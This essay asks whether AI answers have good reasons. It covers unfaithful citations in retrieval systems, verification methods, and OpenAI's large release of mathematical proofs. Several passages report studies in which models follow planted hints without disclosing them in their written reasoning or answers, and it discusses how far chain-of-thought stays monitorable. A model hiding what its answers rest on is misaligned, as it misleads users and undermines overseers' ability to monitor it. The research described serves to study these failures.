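Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, cites a definition under which an output is a hallucination if its source doesn't fully support it, even if parts of it happen to match the facts. Some hallucinations contradict the source, such as a summary that dates the first Ebola vaccine's approval to 2021 when the source gives 2019. Others add claims that the source neither confirms nor denies, and these claims may be true.

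Šekrst notes that an AI hallucination, unlike a human one, doesn't so far correspond to any mental state. Some writers therefore prefer other words, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a dispute over whether "bullshit" or "confabulation" is better.

If an AI hallucination must be false by definition, it can't be veridical. If it only has to be unsupported, the parallel to Ruth's case is a correct output without proper support, such as a true claim with a citation that played no part in producing it.

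### Citations that played no part

Many systems search for relevant passages, give them to a language model, and have it write an answer that cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped to cause the statement. If a model is asked for the capital of Germany, its answer and citation look the same whether it got "Berlin" from the passage or produced "Berlin" from its training and then cited a passage that happens to support it.

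To tell these apart, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time if the passage was random, 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

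Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

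They also checked how often the model would cite each passage without the added words. When they used passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it had cited all of them before the change and cited between 79 and 90 per cent of them somewhere in the new answer, so the high rate isn't evidence that the added words caused the citations. For relevant passages that it hadn't cited, the rate without the added words was zero, so the added words account for the whole effect.

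Khan and Bhuyan compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had developed from it by rewarding correct answers. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each model cited the altered passage.

| Set of questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
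| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers didn't noticeably improve the citations. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search's citations got worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, though not one of two or three. It also prevented the agents from doing their own searches, which they do in normal use. Still, we should expect this result if the reward depends only on whether the answer is true, since citing the passage the model used then earns no extra reward.

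Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it might instead just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This interpretation seems strained in the cartoon case, because the added fragment breaks off before naming a part. But even there, the test shows only that a few words can redirect a citation. The model may have used the article about Ledger the first time.

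van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other to see what made it start a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, a good deal depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, though the question itself was the same in both runs. The activity at the answer, "Kampala," was not among the most decisive factors. This suggests that the model can decide on a citation by matching names, in parallel with producing the answer.

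### Hints that go unmentioned

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and we might hope to find the real basis for their answers in that reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions. He asked each question first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included the opinion of a Stanford professor, a statement that the model had chosen that answer before, and an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key.

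In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. According to one automated judge, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A second method of judging gave 82.6 per cent overall, so the figures depend partly on what counts as acknowledgement. Models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent) and the stolen key most often (79.4 per cent).

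The final answers revealed much less. By a rougher, keyword-based count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in 10,506 cases. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 per cent of them, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

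In an influential 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figures are higher, with 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful. He used more explicit hints and a broader test of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them still followed simple hints, often without disclosing it in their written reasoning. With complex hints, which take some working out, undisclosed use fell to about chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always disclosed them. Written reasoning seems to be a better guide to what a model bases its answer on when the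 model needs to write the reasoning down to reach that answer.

Following a hint isn't always a mistake. A professor's opinion is ordinarily a good reason to believe something in her subject, and it scored zero here only because Young made every hint wrong. His cases also differ from Ruth's because the hinted answers were false. Young mentions a study by Cornish and Rogers that comes closer to her case. On 445 logical puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. When a helpful hint leads to the right answer, the written reasoning can look like an independent solution.

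### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A correct answer can also come from reasoning that contains a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 such cases. In eight, the model corrected the mistake or made it while exploring an idea that it didn't use. Seven mistakes concerned side issues, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed only in the remaining two. One concerned how a mute on the bridge of a violin changes certain quantities in a mathematical model of the instrument. The argument was bad, but the answer was right because the mute's extra mass also lowers the quantity in question.

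Those two answers are right by luck, like Ruth's belief about the cup. The other 22 show that flawed reasoning isn't always a bad basis. The same caution applies to *GRACE* (2026), which checks whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to the text it was given. Of the pieces of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 per cent still reached the correct answer. Some models corrected themselves. Others ignored the text and relied on something they had memorized that happened to match the expected answer. If what they had memorized was well founded, their basis may still have been good.

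Reasoning can also be incomplete. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which tested 20 models on questions about images, describes correct answers with "cherry-picked" reasoning. In one case, a model used a calculation shortcut instead of checking the geometry.

### Where the parallel fails

Ruth's experience comes before her belief and sustains it, whereas the model may produce a citation or an explanation after its answer is settled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

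An idle citation is therefore more like the trial evidence in Miss Not's case than like Ruth's hallucination. Miss Not could have recited that evidence, but it wasn't why she thought Mansour guilty. The model may even be better placed than she was. If it learned from many good sources that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it may have a good basis for its answer and merely misreport that basis. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model would in that case cite itself or give no citation.

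A closer parallel requires the model to use something unconnected to the facts. Suppose a faulty search tool returns a made-up web page that says a shop closes at six. The model reads the page, answers "six," and cites the page. By coincidence, the shop does close at six. The citation is both correct and faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the page supports the answer and helped to cause it. But the page is unconnected to the shop, just as Ruth's experience was unconnected to the cup.

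We then face the same choice of types. If the model's reason is "a page that the search tool returned," it may get a high grade, because such pages usually lead to knowledge. If the reason is "a page that the tool invented," it gets 0. So if AI systems have reasons at all, the objection applies to them too. But it is less persuasive here, because the model reads a page rather than having an experience that ought to put it in contact with the shop. The model is more like the traveller who trusted the rail company's website on the day it was wrong, and she seemed to have a good ground for her belief.

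## Can an AI system's reasons be graded when the right answer is unknown?

Suppose a chemist asks a language model whether a compound that nobody has made yet will dissolve in water. The model answers "yes" and cites a passage about a similar compound. The chemist doesn't know whether the answer is true or whether the model based it on the passage.

She can investigate the second question by altering the passage and asking again, as in the tests of faithfulness. She doesn't need to settle the first question or have the ground truth (an independently established right answer).

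If the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage but also had a second basis for the same answer, such as something it learned in training. The chemist can look for a second basis by asking the question without any passage. If the model replies that it doesn't know, it probably had no second basis.

Such tests can show what type of reason the model has, but not how good that type is. We would need t(R), the share of beliefs based on such reasons that are true, or k(R), the share that are knowledge, to grade the type. Measuring either seems to require an answer key, and researchers have tried several substitutes for the key.

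### Working out accuracy from agreement

Under strong assumptions, we can work out how accurate several systems are just from how often they agree. Suppose that systems A, B and C answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and that the right answer is "yes" for half of them. Suppose also that each system is as likely to be wrong when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no," and that the systems' errors are independent given the truth. This means that once we fix the right answer to a question, one system's being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

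Nobody knows the right answers, but we can count how often each pair agrees. A and B agree on 74 per cent of the questions, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent.

Let Xi be system i's answer and Y the right answer, with +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let ai be the system's accuracy. The product XiXj is +1 when two systems agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average, E[XiXj], is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. This is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C.

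The same averages depend on the accuracies. System i gives the right answer, Y, with probability ai and the opposite answer, −Y, with probability 1 − ai. Given Y, its average answer is therefore aiY − (1 − ai)Y = (2ai − 1)Y. Because the errors are independent given Y, the average of the product is the product of the averages, (2ai − 1)(2aj − 1)Y². Since Y² is always 1, we get

E[XiXj] = (2ai − 1)(2aj − 1).

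Now write c for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a system that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. The three agreement rates give three equations:

- cA × cB = 0.48
- cA × cC = 0.32
- cB × cC = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives cA² = 0.64. If A does better than chance, cA is 0.8, which makes cB 0.6 and cC 0.4. The accuracies of A, B and C are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. As a check, A and B should both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, which adds up to the 74 per cent we counted.

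We have to assume that the systems beat chance because accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same rates of agreement. We also need at least three systems. With only A and B, agreement of 0.74 would fit a perfect system paired with one that is right 74 per cent of the time. The list of questions also has to be long. With 500 questions, B and C could easily, by chance, agree on 60 per cent instead of 62, which would raise the estimate for A from 0.9 to about 0.94.

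The derivation doesn't use the fact that half the right answers are "yes" and half are "no", but this balance helps us check whether a system's errors are symmetric. Three systems that answer "no" to everything always agree, so the method gives each an accuracy of 1, although they are right only half the time. We would notice that their errors weren't symmetric, because a system with symmetric errors should answer "yes" to about half the questions on a balanced list.

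### When systems share their errors

Failures of independence are harder to notice. Suppose A, B and C are copies of one system with an accuracy of 0.6, and they always give the same answer. Every agreement rate is 1, so the method estimates an accuracy of 1.0 for each. Asking more questions doesn't help, since the copies agree on those too.

Partial copying also does a lot of damage. Suppose three systems are each right 60 per cent of the time. On some questions they all take their answer from a common source, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, and on the rest they err independently.

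| Share of questions answered from the common source | Agreement between any two systems | Accuracy the method returns | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Adding a fourth system, D, lets us partly check the assumptions, because the six agreement rates must be consistent with only four accuracies. For example, cA × cB × cC × cD should be the same whether we pair A with B and C with D, or A with C and B with D. If it isn't, one of the assumptions is false. Passing this test doesn't show that the assumptions are true, since four copies of one system would also pass.

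Real language models learn from much of the same text, so we should expect them to share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be about 33 per cent. Models with the same developer or design shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a problem for the agreement method, because people will consult the most capable models on questions nobody can check.

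One remedy is to include a source whose errors have different causes. The chemist might learn more from a physical simulation of her compound than from another chatbot, even if the simulation is less accurate, because it isn't based on the texts the chatbots learned from. This is better than correcting for a measured amount of overlap, because researchers can measure overlap only on questions with known answers, and we would have to assume that it is the same on the others.

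### Consistent and coherent answers

A cheaper approach needs only one model. Models choose their words partly at random, so a user can ask the same question several times and trust only the answers that stay the same. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) compared his own system with a version of this approach, which asked a model twice and flagged any claims that differed. It caught 45 per cent of the errors he had planted and raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the responses without errors.

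Variation between a model's answers is some evidence of error, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* that such signals depend on the model and the task and aren't yet a stable sign of error. Consistency is even weaker evidence that an answer is right. If a model has learned a mistake from its training text, it may repeat the mistake every time, and checking its answer against five more samples is like looking at Ruth's stopped clock five more times.

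Another approach is to look for coherence between answers to different questions. A model that affirms both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched models' internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Answers read from that feature were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' ordinary answers. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for sets of consistent answers that a model could predict from one another, then trained the model on them. On several standard tests, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

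These results are impressive, but Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many features other than truth also pass the coherence test Burns and colleagues used. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the method could detect which word was there instead of which answer was true. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, since the events in a good novel fit together too. A model's coherent answers may likewise mislead the chemist by expressing a theory that most chemists accept but that is wrong about her compound.

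### Carrying over grades from other questions

The most common approach is to test a system on questions with known answers and assume that it does equally well on the rest. This works if the two sets of questions are similar. Often they aren't, because what makes a question hard to check, such as a lack of earlier work on it, also makes it hard to answer. The woman who grew up among beech trees had an excellent record that anyone could have verified, but it didn't show how well she would do among elms.

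Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, found a gap of this kind. They wrote 3,000 questions that a model should find difficult or impossible to answer. The questions were about things they had invented, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or values missing from a document they had supplied. Their score combines how often a model holds back or hedges, how often it avoids flatly stating something false, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer.

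Şenol and colleagues scored fourteen models on restraint and calibration. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did almost perfectly on a test of finding information in a document. Success on that test was therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave near the limits of its knowledge. But the researchers had to know the answers to score the models, and they did not measure accuracy on open questions. Nobody can directly measure how badly grades carry over to questions without known answers, because that would require the answers.

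A compromise is to use questions whose answers only a few people know. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians who work in the relevant fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI judged at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct after hearing from experts, but one it had been confident about was wrong. Tests like this come closer to the questions we care about, but ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. If five of ten attempts are right, a long-run success rate of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be surprising.

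### Checking claims against records

When a model uses tools, there may be a record of what they returned. In Basu's system, the program that runs the tools writes a receipt for each use and signs it with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one. If the model reports three emails from Alice, the system checks the receipt to see whether the model searched the email and how many messages the search found.

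Basu borrowed his classification of claims from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes sources of knowledge such as perception, inference and testimony. A claim taken directly from a tool's output counts as perception. A claim like "Alice seems worried about the deadline" counts as inference, and the system checks only that the underlying emails exist. The system then gives each claim a trust level, and Basu measured how many claims at each level were true.

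| Trust level | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|
| Fully verified | 98.7% |
| Mostly verified | 94.2% |
| Partial | 82.5% |
| Ungrounded (no tool evidence) | 71.2% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% |

This is close to a table of t(R) for different types of reason. But Basu calculated the figures using an answer key. He constructed 1,800 responses and planted errors in 1,200 of them. The system caught 91 per cent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the 600 clean responses. Real errors may be subtler than the ones he planted.

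Even if the system caught real errors as well as planted ones, the chance that a passing response is correct would depend on how common errors are. At these rates, 108 of the faulty responses and 576 of the clean ones in Basu's set would pass, so about 84 per cent of passing responses would be free of planted errors. If only one response in ten were faulty, the figure would be 99 per cent. We can't tell which figure applies to a model in ordinary use without knowing how often it errs, which is what we were trying to find out.

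Receipts also can't show that a tool returned the truth, or that the model reasoned well from what the tool returned. When the faulty search tool invented a page saying that the shop closes at six, its receipt would have been valid whether or not the shop closed then. So the system checks something like faithfulness to the evidence, but not how good the evidence is.

### Could anything catch every error?

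All of these methods miss some errors. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue that any method must. In one of their examples, a patient, Jen, can have two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver a drug at rates a1 and a2. The AI has to divide the time between them so that she gets a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible. If one rate is higher, she should have only the treatment with that rate. If the rates are equal, any division that delivers the dose is equally good.

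If each problem of this kind comes in one fixed wording, there is a program that gets them all right. The difficulty arises when an AI must accept every equivalent wording, because a question can then describe a rate by a computer program that prints its digits. Two such programs may print the same digits for a very long time before they differ, and an AI that always answers has to give its answer at some point. Bastounis and colleagues show how to use an AI's own code to write questions on which it fails. There are infinitely many such questions, and more time or memory doesn't eliminate them. They call this a paradox because the AI fails at problems that a narrower program can solve, and it fails because it is meant to handle every equivalent wording.

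Detecting these errors is strictly harder than solving the problems. Even with a correct answer to compare, a checker can't always tell whether the AI was right, because some problems have several correct answers and the AI may have given a different one. Using randomness doesn't help, since no randomized checker can have a better than even chance of being right on every input.

These results assume that the AI always answers, that it accepts every equivalent wording, including numbers given as programs, and that questions can be any length. Current models have length limits and can decline to answer. Bastounis and colleagues reply that an AI with human-level intelligence couldn't have a length limit, because a person could scroll to the end of any string of digits and read off the last one, and an AI that imitated people would have to do the same. This seems weak support for a claim about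 all human-level intelligence, since people can't understand arbitrarily long questions.

Even if we accept the assumptions, the theorem is only about guarantees that cover every input, so a checker could still be right about 99 per cent of the questions chemists actually ask. Since t(R) is an average over the beliefs people form in some set of conditions, the paradox doesn't prevent us from estimating it.

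Bastounis and colleagues also prove that an AI can avoid wrong answers on their collection of problems if it is allowed to say "I don't know." Such an AI works for a set number of minutes and then either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. With enough time, it solves every problem that has just one right answer. Beliefs based on its answers would have a t of 1, however many questions it left unanswered.

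### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians already have something similar. In a language such as Lean, they can write a proof so exactly that a program can check every step without an answer key or any trust in whoever wrote the proof. This is the strongest of the substitutes, but it works only for questions that someone can state exactly and answer by deduction, so the chemist can't use it to find out whether a real sample dissolves.

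On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, presenting results from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, whereas all ten results the company released in August had one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

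If every result with a Lean proof is correct, then at least 42 per cent of the results are correct, and t for the whole collection is between 0.42 and 1. If half of the others are also correct, t is 0.71. We can't assume that the others are as likely to be correct as the ones with Lean proofs, because an argument with a gap would be hard to put into Lean.

We also can't carry over a success rate from earlier problems. The figure of 372 is about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to the model, whereas Leech and colleagues give the rate from an earlier announcement as 45 per cent. These rates measure how many problems the model solved, not how many of its claimed solutions are true, but they show how much results can depend on the choice of problems. The grade may also depend on how we describe the type of reason. "The model produced a proof and OpenAI chose to publish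 it" is a different type from "the model produced a proof," and may well have a higher t.

#### What people have found since

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A reader who took the three papers as independent evidence that the model's methods were sound would have been mistaken, because the same error undermined all three.

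OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but this includes only the errors that somebody had found in a day.

Checking the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make it easier to judge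 how the company selected its successes.

Asking another model whether a result is correct gives a quick verdict but may not settle the question. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release. The reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination." If the result and this verdict conflict, at least one of the two models is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A favourable verdict wouldn't have settled much either, because models from the same company are especially likely to share errors.

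#### Proofs of what?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone has written in Lean, but it can't check that this statement means the same as the problem mathematicians were trying to solve. A small error in a definition could turn a famous conjecture into something trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Somebody who understands both has to compare them, though this is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

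A related difficulty arose after OpenAI published a paper in September with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid motion, and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, who also worked on the consistent reasoning paradox, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

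If Hansen is right, we have good evidence for the answer but not for the reason given in the paper. A mathematician who believes the result because she checked the Lean code has an excellent reason. One who believes it because she read the paper is relying on an argument that the Lean code doesn't verify, so the code's success is little evidence of how good her reason is.

Outsiders have even less evidence in a later case. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. For everyone else, the only reason to believe the result is that OpenAI has announced it. We can grade announcements by how often earlier ones turned out to be true, but we can't use that grade to assess the reasoning in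 the proof.

### What knowledge would add

Suppose one of these methods works and we learn that t is 0.9 for some type of reason. Then k is at most 0.9, but it could be far lower, and we cannot determine how much lower from the systems' answers alone.

Suppose two systems give the same answers to a thousand questions about compounds. The first works out each answer competently from the compound's structure. The second follows a pattern in how the questions are worded, which happens to fit this list. The systems are equally accurate and agree equally often with any third system. But the first system's correct answers may be knowledge, or may give knowledge to people who rely on it, whereas the second's are right by luck. We could use a complete answer key to measure t, but not k, because it wouldn't distinguish the two systems.

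To estimate k, we would first have to find out what the answers are based on, which we can do by altering the inputs. If rewording the questions changes the second system's answers, they depend at least partly on the wording. We would also have to find out whether the basis is properly connected to the truth. Lewis's test for seeing suggests varying the facts and checking whether the answers change with them. The chemist could ask about compounds that are similar to hers but have known solubilities, some high and some low. She could then check the system's answers against known ones, though only for some nearby questions.

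In mathematics, we can vary the question but not the facts, because a true theorem couldn't have been false. For example, we could remove a necessary condition from a theorem the model has proved, making the statement false, and see whether the model "proves" that too. If it often does, someone who trusts the model about the original theorem is right only by luck.

Testing the model can't settle everything we need to know. If the model answers "yes" only because 95 per cent of compounds of this general kind dissolve, t is about 0.95, but k depends, as it did in the lottery, on whether statistics alone can give knowledge.

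The gap between t and k also depends on who believes the theorem and why. A mathematician who runs the Lean checker and confirms that the formal statement matches the problem can plausibly know that a theorem is true without following the proof. For people like her, k is close to t. Someone else might have believed a theorem because of one of the fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI later revised. If the theorem was true but the original proof had a serious gap, her belief was true and reasonable but probably not knowledge. Suppose nine out of ten theorems without Lean proofs are true, but one in six of the true ones rests on a broken argument. Then, for readers who rely on those arguments, t is 0.9 and k is at most 0.75.
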